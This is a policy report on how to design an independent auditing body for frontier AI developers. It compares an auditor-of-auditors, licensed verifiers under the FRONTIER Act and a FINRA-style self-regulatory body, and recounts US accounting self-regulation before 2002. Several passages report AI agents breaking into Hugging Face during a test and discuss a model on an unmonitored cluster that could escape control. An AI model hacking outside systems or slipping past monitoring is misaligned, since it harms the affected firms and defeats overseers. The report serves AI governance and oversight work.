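# How to Design an Independent Auditing Body for Frontier AI Developers

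## What an AI auditing body is and what exists today

An AI auditing body is an organisation that checks, for the benefit of people outside the company, whether developers of the most capable AI models keep those models safe and secure. It may examine the developers itself, or it may license, inspect and discipline the private auditors who do. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, does the second job in US finance: it inspects the accounting firms that audit companies rather than auditing companies itself. No US federal law yet assigns either job for AI. As of December 2026, oversight consists of a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, some state laws (chiefly California's), and a few outside evaluators whom developers have given access on negotiated terms.

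The case for outside checks starts with the fact that much of the evidence on whether a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) is careful has to stay confidential and takes expertise to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more cannot solve this problem by itself, and that a company hurrying to release a product has little incentive to look for reasons to wait.

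### Who checks whom

Suppose a developer claims that its security measures protect its model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves. A thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards. Customers, insurers and governments would like to know whether the claim is true, but the developer cannot publish the details they would need to check it without helping thieves.

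An AI auditor is a firm or nonprofit that inspects an AI developer. To check how well a developer protects its model weights from theft, the auditor might trace which machines hold copies, read the logs of who opened them, interview the security staff, and hire hackers to try to steal a dummy file. It then reports a conclusion that outsiders can rely on without seeing the evidence themselves. Brundage and colleagues place the theft of weights under information security, one of four categories of risk they want audits to cover. The others are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

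An auditor needs a standard to measure a developer against. Security that would stop a careless employee may not stop a foreign intelligence service, so a standards writer has to decide which of the two a developer must withstand. In US finance, two bodies write the standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board sets the rules companies follow when preparing their accounts, and the PCAOB sets the rules auditors follow when testing the accounts of public companies. AI would need both sets of rules, because a standard for protecting model weights does not specify how hard an auditor should try to break that protection.

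An overseer would review the auditor's files, normally without repeating its tests, to check whether the tests took place, whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and whether the auditor had earlier sold the developer the security system it later praised. If the work was bad, the overseer could fine the auditor or take away its licence. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up such an "auditor of auditors" as a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Several coauthors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would gain from a larger audit market, although the overseer they recommend would also police them.

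Punishing a developer requires a government regulator with statutory powers. An auditor can refuse to give a clean report, and an overseer has authority only over auditors. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues companies that mislead investors. It also supervises the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, by approving the board's rules and budget and hearing appeals from its decisions. A developer that lied about its weights could today face legal action under general law and a few state statutes. California, for example, has sued OpenAI after a series of incidents that included a break-in by the company's AI agents at the AI firm Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor that vouched for the false claim would face less risk of punishment, because nobody yet oversees AI auditors.

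### Independence, assurance and capture

An auditor is independent in fact if only the evidence affects its judgment, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew of all its ties would still believe that. An auditor who owns shares in the developer might judge the weight protections honestly, but no outsider could tell, so independence rules mostly regulate ties, which other people can see. California's new law on AI auditors, AB 1405, takes this approach. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an auditor may not take on work where a financial, business, employment or other interest "would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity". The auditor also may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company in the previous 12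 months.

Assurance is how much confidence an audit entitles other people to place in a claim. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels and regard the first, at which auditors still rely heavily on what the company gives them, as the peak of current practice in AI. The second corresponds to what financial auditors call reasonable assurance, with more access to non-public information and less taken on trust. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for now; at the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer. The levels differ greatly in what they can establish about the stolen-weights claim. A first-level auditor might confirm that the protections work on every server it was shown, but be unable to say whether another copy of the weights sits on a server that nobody mentioned. The public tends to read a clean audit as a guarantee anyway,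 a mismatch that accountants call the expectations gap.

Self-regulation is an arrangement in which an industry's own firms write and enforce the rules that bind them, usually through a body they belong to and often under a government supervisor. Its standing danger is regulatory capture, in which a body meant to restrain an industry comes to serve it instead. Money and the hope of a future job can bring this about, and so can plain familiarity. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, who called seating outside evaluators among a developer's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". (Anthropic has since given six METR researchers access on a par with its own employees', as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported.)

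Recusal, in which a decision-maker steps aside from a case because of a tie to someone in it, is one defence against capture. If the overseer accused an auditor of approving a developer's inadequate protections for its model weights, a panel member who used to run security for that developer would not take part in the case.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Under the Accord, as Infosecurity Magazine summarises it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

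1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

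Most of this concerns what a model might do. The list does not mention theft of the weights, so an Accord auditor might never check the claim in the example above, though a company could choose to include it.

The Accord has no legal force. As National Law Review points out, it contains no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. Trump described it to reporters as "morally binding", and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that he called the approach corporate "self-policing". The text acknowledges that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

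The Accord also had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on the board committee is softer. The companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

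The deadline for appointing auditors falls up to a month before the deadline for the standards, which are the companies' own. An auditor asked only whether controls are "operating as intended" can truthfully answer yes even if the controls were designed to do little. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly and set common standards, which for now makes the audited companies collectively the closest thing AI has to a standards body. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

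### What the Accord leaves open

Nobody has said who qualifies as an auditor. The Accord contains no test of competence or independence, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, warns that careless auditors will undercut careful ones on price. Both sources have a commercial interest, since Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and stricter entry rules would probably favour established firms like Schellman and A-LIGN. But the gap they describe is real, and lawyers who don't sell audits have also identified it.

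Who qualifies as an auditor is also a political matter. Administration officials had long distrusted the groups best placed to do audits because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If the government ever approves auditors, this distrust will affect which groups it accepts.

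The Accord does not specify who pays the auditor, but under the December statement each company hires its own. Unless someone arranges otherwise, the result is auditee-pays, meaning that the company under audit picks the auditor and pays the fee. National Law Review argues that an auditor chosen this way can still do a meaningful review, but that its credibility depends on the safeguards around it. The Accord includes no such safeguards. ITPro reports that OpenAI has presented its recent agreements with four outside evaluators as support for its Accord commitments.

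If the auditor finds that a developer's monitoring would miss a model breaking into outside systems, the report goes to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. But according to National Law Review, the Accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious finding or require anyone to publish it. The company could keep selling the model while it decided what to do, and its customers and the government might never learn of the finding.

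The Accord also has no procedure for disciplining bad auditors. California has gone furthest towards creating one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* described as the first of their kind in the nation. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, due to open in 2027, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell a covered audit in California without registering. The state's Government Operations Agency can investigate complaints, remove offenders from the registry and refer cases to the attorney general. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations.

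But a covered audit must assess controls necessary for compliance with state law, so a review that a company commissions only to honour the Accord may well fall outside the definition. California also does not require developers to undergo audits. Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, whose principles include independent third-party evaluation.

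The Accord has one sentence about auditors, and anyone who wants to build an institution on it must first decide whether the body will be a government agency, a private organisation under a government supervisor, or a market of licensed auditors. They must also decide who chooses and pays the auditors, and how to fund the body so that the companies it judges cannot cut its income. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a developer that refuses to join may keep selling its models. They would also have to decide which past jobs, fees and shareholdings disqualify a person from judging a case, and whether someone with such ties should sit out a single case or every disciplinary vote. The body's independence from politicians must be settled too, because a body protected from the industry may still be exposed to the government of the day. Financial auditing has already faced nearly all of these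 issues. The two remaining questions are empirical ones about whether independent inspection improved financial audits and how much of that experience applies to AI.

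## Three forms the body could take

Current proposals differ in how directly the body would deal with AI developers. An overseer of private auditors would accredit, inspect and discipline the firms that audit developers, but would not deal with developers itself. In a market of licensed verifiers, a government department would license competing private organisations, the largest developers would have to hire one, and the department could act on that organisation's reports. A supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) would be a private body with the developers as its members. It would write their rules, examine them with its own staff and penalise breaches, while a government agency would approve the rules and hear appeals.

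Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model internally to write code. The developer has software to catch the model if it tries to break into outside computers, but the software does not cover one of the clusters of machines on which the model runs. Nothing has gone wrong yet. Somebody has to find this gap, somebody has to rule on whether it matters, and the developer may want to contest the ruling.

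### An overseer of private auditors

Under the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues recommend, the developer's own auditor would have to find the blind spot, and its success would depend on the depth of the audit. Of their four AI Assurance Levels, they recommend the first as a baseline for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. A first-level auditor can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, so one hired to test a released product might never learn that the cluster exists. A second-level auditor examines the whole company and would be more likely to find it.

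The developer might also open the cluster a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically once any of them stops being true. A finding that the monitoring covers every cluster, for example, would lapse when a new cluster came into use. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes daily.

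The auditor also decides whether the blind spot matters by comparing the monitoring with the developer's stated policies, any applicable regulations and industry best practice. The developer gets a structured chance to correct factual errors, but not to appeal the findings. Its board and executives, and in some cases a regulator, then receive the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

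The overseer would step in only if the auditor had missed the blind spot through carelessness, or had seen it and kept quiet. It could then revoke the auditor's accreditation, and the auditor could appeal to a government agency if Congress copied the PCAOB's arrangements. Throughout, the developer could leave the cluster unmonitored, because no one in the chain has the authority to require monitoring. Brundage and colleagues hope that pressure will come from government buyers who insist on audits and insurers who make clear which AI risks they cover. That would influence a developer that needs federal contracts or insurance more than one that needs neither.

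Their proposal, published in January 2026, is a recommendation to policymakers, not a draft law. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works, has since called the main bill in Congress "a step in the right direction" and asked the bill's sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions, in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

### Competing licensed verifiers

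That bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess the biggest developers. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, traces the idea to the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023. In such a market, the government sets the goal, and licensed private regulators compete over how to reach it.

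The bill sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish a safety framework; hire a third party each year to audit compliance with it |
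| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The sponsors mean to reach only a few companies. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, spoke of a "handful" in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. King objects that a company must meet every test to fall in the top tier, so a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and avoid that tier because it had nothing to sell yet. Such a company would also miss the middle tier, which requires revenue too, so it would not need an outside audit. King also objects that the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, the law could stop covering dangerous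 models.

If the developer with the blind spot is in the top tier, its IVO has a good chance of finding the problem, because the developer must give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request, and the assessment covers models in internal use. The test the IVO must then apply is odder. It must decide whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, because the model helps someone make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

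So the IVO would have to estimate whether a model on the unwatched cluster could do a billion dollars of damage, and also how much good it is likely to do. Security engineers have no special skill at estimating the good. A sufficiently useful model could pass this test despite carrying a great deal of risk. Two competent IVOs could also disagree about the same model, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

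The IVO must report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO concludes between reports that its earlier approval no longer holds, it must say so within seven days, and the developer's answer must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after that.

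The developer could still refuse to fix the blind spot. It would face fines of up to $1 million a day for denying access, failing to respond or misleading the Under Secretary, but the bill contains no express duty to make the corrections that an IVO recommends. The legal consequences of refusing would depend largely on the developer's own published framework. If the framework promised to monitor every cluster, the developer would be breaking its legal duty to follow it, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction and fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer that had promised less would face less legal risk, though its framework would have to include whatever minimum content the Under Secretary set. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, strongly supports the bill, but its main request for improvement is that the government have ways to make companies close gaps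 before a catastrophe is imminent.

If an IVO judges a catastrophic risk to be imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there is no time. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to justify the order at the hearing, but also decides the outcome or picks the officer who conducts it. Courts can hear only constitutional claims until the Secretary issues a final order, which lasts 90 days and which the Secretary can renew on fresh findings. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district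 court in Washington, and then in the court of appeals. The district court may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

This procedure would also restrain the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes it as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Officials have improvised until now. Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts how the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model, then lifted them after informal negotiations.

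The bill is stricter with verifiers than with developers in one respect. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete, if it loses its independence from the industry, or if it departs from its approved plan in a way that seriously impairs its work. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models the IVO approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. An IVO that overlooked the blind spot could therefore lose its business. The rule also gives every IVO a reason to list each conceivable weakness, which might make the unwatched cluster hard to find in a long report. The bill sets up no special appeal for an IVO that loses its licence, so the IVO would presumably have to rely on general administrative law.

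The threat of losing their licences has to be the main thing that keeps IVOs honest, because the bill rules out almost all lawsuits against them. If a model that a licensed IVO has assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and they must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital chain that lost its computer systems could recover nothing from the IVO, even if the IVO had lied. Some protection is probably necessary, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt any IVO. The threat of revocation is credible only if other IVOs can take over the work, and nobody knows how many there will be. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the number and capacity of IVOs.

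King expects competition to raise standards, arguing that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. That seems right about slowness, but a developer that knows what an incompetent verifier would miss might be quite happy to use it, and the licence would then be the only safeguard.

### A supervised self-regulatory organisation

The model for an AI SRO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. It would get most of its money from industry and have independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. At first, developers would volunteer their models for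 review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market, and the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

A review tied to release would miss models that have not been released. Hassabis would encourage good internal security as a best practice, but his essay has no procedure for ruling on a breach or hearing an appeal. Two other plans are known in outline. Thomas reports that Google adopted the FINRA structure in June, under the name "FARO", and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator with a similar structure that would report to the SEC. Thomas finds that the proposals so far leave out most of the institutional detail, especially on enforcement, and tries to provide it.

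In Thomas's design, the SRO's own enforcement staff would look for the blind spot. They would audit developers at every stage, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The staff might also learn of the problem from safety officers inside the company. Each developer would name such officers, who would sit on a committee spanning all the companies, with direct access to the SRO's board. The SRO could license the officers personally, so that their professional standing did not depend on their employer. An officer whose managers had decided to leave the cluster unwatched could take the matter to the committee.

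If the developer disputed the staff's finding, the two sides would first try to settle, aiming to fix the monitoring rather than punish anyone. Formal adjudication would be rare. A developer that lost could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the government supervisor, then to a federal court. Thomas does not say who would hear the case before it reached the board, so it is unclear whether employees of rival companies could help decide it. The SRO would handle lighter sanctions, such as extra testing or closer monitoring. Only the supervisor could impose suspensions and heavy fines, and it could act directly if the SRO did nothing. The FRONTIER Act as introduced also allows fines before an emergency, but mainly for breaking the developer's own framework or the Act's duties on reporting and access, whereas Thomas's SRO could penalise a developer for breaching safety rules that the developer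 had not written.

Everything depends on whether a body made up of developers would use those powers on developers. Thomas relies on several safeguards:

- Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, roughly as at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.
- Member companies would elect the industry governors jointly, so that no company had a seat of its own.
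- The supervisor could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write it if the SRO's response was inadequate.
- A legal duty to enforce the rules would bind the SRO, and the supervisor could punish it for neglecting that duty.

The power to demand rules matters because, as Thomas admits, an SRO's best strategy, if left to itself, would be to write only the minimum the law required. The proposal is weaker on how independent governors are chosen. A new one would need the support of a majority of the sitting independents and a majority of the industry governors. Thomas wants this so that developers respect the people who judge them, but it also lets the industry governors reject anyone they have reason to fear.

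Thomas also counts on rivalry among members. Any rule burdens some companies more than others, the argument goes, so some member will always want it enforced. This is plausible for FINRA, which has thousands of member firms, but there are so few frontier developers that each could be lenient with the others and expect the same in return.

Critics of FINRA doubt that it works so well even among brokers. They complain that its fines are too low to deter, and that it has been slow to use its stronger tools, such as the power to label a brokerage with a long history of misconduct a "restricted firm" and make it set money aside. FINRA labelled no firms in the power's first year. That may be a sign of reluctance, but firms may also have cleaned up their conduct or left the business to avoid the label. The complaint about fines probably applies more directly to AI. A fine that would hurt a small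 brokerage is trivial to a developer with billions of dollars in revenue, which may be why Thomas leaves substantial fines to the supervisor.

### Whether the body has to be private

Thomas favors an SRO over an ordinary agency, arguing that government lacks the expertise, cannot pay for it, makes rules too slowly, and depends on money from Congress that may not arrive. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory fix each of these problems, but maintains that it has never given a direct regulator all the necessary freedoms, whereas it has repeatedly given them to SROs in finance, energy and horse racing.

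The claim about expertise is only partly true. Developers know more than anyone about their own models, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small group in the Commerce Department, already develops tests for advanced AI. Thomas would build the SRO's supervisor around CAISI. Hassabis would have the standards body work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on national security tests. Whichever form the government chooses, it needs people who understand the subject, because a supervisor without them could only rubber-stamp what the SRO proposed.

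Pay is the strongest of the four. Thomas assumes that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, and it is hard to imagine Congress paying civil servants that much. But Congress has exempted several financial regulators from the normal federal pay scale, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sets its own salaries and is funded by fees from the banks. None of these agencies pays anything near $1 million, but an agency could hire outside testers for the scarcest skills. The FRONTIER Act is in effect a way of doing that at the developers' expense.

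The SRO has less of a speed advantage than it first appears. In Thomas's own design, no rule takes effect until the supervisor approves it, because courts do not allow Congress to hand lawmaking to a private body without government control. Hassabis hopes to update tests perhaps every quarter, which would be possible only if a new test did not count as a new rule. The FRONTIER Act seeks the same flexibility by keeping technical methods out of the general regulations, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write. Each IVO would instead set out its methods in a plan, which has to explain how they will keep pace with the technology.

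The FRONTIER Act shows why it is reasonable to distrust congressional funding. It lets the Under Secretary charge developers for the cost of registering them, but provides no fee to cover licensing IVOs. The bill as introduced authorises no money for CAISI, though King notes that the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year. But the remedy is a dedicated source of income, such as the levy on computing providers that Thomas proposes, which Congress could give to a public agency as easily as to a private body.

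These claims make a good case for private testers but a much weaker one for letting private bodies decide what developers must fix. Finding the blind spot takes scarce and expensive skills, while requiring the developer to fix it takes judgment and legal authority. Thomas says the SRO's governors would likewise need political sense and a talent for adversarial oversight more than scientific eminence.

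Some members of Congress would have the government do more of the work itself. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would require high-risk systems to be tested in isolated government facilities before release and let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But public control does not guarantee wide coverage. The Kill Switch Act applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had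 not released. The bill would also not cover the unwatched cluster, because its model is unreleased.

Anthropic has taken two positions that are hard to reconcile. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside developers, and government power to block risky training. A month earlier, Politico had published a considerably milder confidential bill that the company was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can act at once, and the court reviews the decision later. Without licensing, an evaluator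 who overlooked the blind spot or chose not to mention it would also have no licence to lose. Anthropic said the draft's language on overriding state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

### Where the proposals stand

None of these bodies exists, and the FRONTIER Act is the proposal furthest along. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte still hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December.

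Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan outlined a tougher version that would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would answer Fathom's criticism. It would also keep stronger state laws in force. The original would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas including third-party audits, which would have endangered the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. The full text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

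A new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so Trahan would have to start again. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Any of these bills would need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of new AI laws as uncertain for that reason.

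No one has introduced a bill specifically to create the SRO. In July Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the Bessent plan, but the Accord that the White House signed in September created no such regulator. A full SRO needs a statute to make membership compulsory and to exempt members' cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Thomas thinks the president could start without one by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements among companies, to set up a voluntary forerunner with antitrust protection. Federal agencies could then buy AI only from developers that followed the forerunner's standards. The Accord's six signatories have already agreed to meet and set common standards, so they could be its first members.

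## The accounting profession's self-regulation and its end in 2002

American accountants have already tried a voluntary system of the kind the Accord's signatories might build. From 1977 to 2002, the firms that audited public companies inspected one another, committees of accountants handled complaints, and a small board of outsiders, the Public Oversight Board (POB), monitored the system and commented on it. The firms' dues funded the board, which could not give them orders. The board dissolved itself a few months after the energy company Enron collapsed, but its worst troubles had begun well before the collapse.

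### How the system worked

The accounting profession set up its self-regulatory system to avoid legislation. In the 1970s the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt, several audits failed, and Congress learned that US companies had bribed foreign officials and hidden the payments from their auditors. Senator Lee Metcalf held hearings in 1977 on whether the federal government should regulate auditors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's trade association, responded with its own scheme, designed in consultation with the SEC. Charles Bowsher, the last chairman of the Public Oversight Board (POB), recounted this history to the Senate in March 2002 and recalled that John Burton, the SEC's chief accountant in 1977, had warned that people would see firms reviewing each other as "mutual back scratching".

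Firms with public clients joined a division of the AICPA called the SEC Practice Section. About 1,200 firms belonged, and they audited some 17,000 public companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). Four bodies did most of the work:

- The section's Executive Committee set the membership rules and the dues, and decided on penalties for firms that broke the rules.
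- The Peer Review Committee ran the programme in which firms inspected one another.
- The Quality Control Inquiry Committee looked into lawsuits that alleged a bad audit of a public company.
- The AICPA's Ethics Division investigated and disciplined individual accountants.

The section's committees were made up entirely of volunteer accountants. The POB could attend their meetings, read their files and publish criticism, but the SEC's *Framework for Enhancing the Quality of Financial Information Through Improvement of Oversight* (2002) notes that it could not order a review of a firm's quality controls or discipline anyone. Its five members represented the public, but in 2001 two of them were former partners of large audit firms. Bowsher had left Arthur Andersen in 1981, and the vice chairman, Donald Kirk, had left Price Waterhouse in 1973.

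### Clean reports for troubled firms

Every three years, each member firm hired another firm to review it. The reviewer examined the firm's quality controls (its procedures for making sure its audits met professional standards) and tested them on a sample of audits. It then issued an unmodified (clean), modified or adverse report, often with a letter suggesting improvements. The Peer Review Committee decided whether to accept the report and whether to demand remedies, and then put the report in a public file.

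In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the "Big 5" audit firms, had found more than 8,000 violations of the rules on auditor independence, some more serious than others. PwC's next peer review, that same year, produced a clean report. The SEC later complained that the peer review report on an unnamed firm, which fits the description of PwC, mentioned neither a need for better independence controls nor the improvements already under way. A firm that has found its own violations and started to fix them may deserve to pass, but people who read only the report would not have learned of the problem.

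The POB could have objected, since its staff followed the PwC review from the planning stage, visited several offices and helped develop the report. The board member assigned to the review was Kirk, the former Price Waterhouse partner. He had left the partnership 27 years earlier, and nothing suggests that it affected his judgment, but an outsider might reasonably have preferred someone else.

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, also received a clean report. Deloitte & Touche had nearly finished its peer review of Andersen in November 2001 when Enron announced that it would correct more than four years of accounts. Deloitte then extended its review to sample audits from the Houston office that had handled Enron and study Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transactions that Enron was restating. It did not examine the Enron audits themselves, because investors had sued over them and peer reviewers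 normally excluded any audit in litigation. The POB's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the result.

Lawsuits tend to follow the worst audits, so this exclusion steered reviewers away from the files most likely to show a problem. The reviewers also had little to measure a firm against. In 1998, at the SEC's request, the POB had appointed a Panel on Audit Effectiveness to study how well audits worked. The Panel considered the profession's quality control standards so general that a firm with weak practices could still pass, according to GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002). (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, was then the General Accounting Office.)

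The Panel also wanted reviewers to regard the POB, rather than the firm under review, as their primary client. Firms would still have hired their own reviewers, but the Panel hoped to change the reviewers' "mind-set" and involve the POB earlier. The AICPA refused, arguing that the Peer Review Committee ran the programme, and had reviewers address their reports to that committee as well as to the firm. The POB replied that running the programme put the committee in the position of a company's management, so it was the wrong body to receive an independent report on the members' performance.

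### Discipline that waited for the courts

In 1998, an audit firm sued by shareholders for allegedly missing a fraud had 30 days to tell the Quality Control Inquiry Committee, which would ask whether the case pointed to a flaw in the firm's quality controls. The committee relied mainly on public documents and on the auditors' colleagues at the firm who had reviewed the audit afterwards. It only occasionally looked at the working papers and did not meet the people who had done the audit. If it suspected that an individual had broken professional standards, it referred the case to the Ethics Division.

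GAO found that the Ethics Division generally deferred cases involving public companies for two to three years, until the lawsuit or government investigation had ended, and then took 18 months on average to investigate. A decision in the 1998 case might have come in 2002. The division could not subpoena documents, compel testimony, or talk to the shareholders or the company whose accounts were in dispute. Its harshest penalty was expulsion from the AICPA, which did not stop an accountant from practising.

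The division delayed its investigations because it had no legal right to keep its files confidential, so the shareholders' lawyers could have obtained whatever the accountant told its investigators. Division staff told GAO that with such a right they could have investigated during the lawsuit. Subpoena power would have made their investigations better but not much faster. The profession could not give itself either power, because both required legislation.

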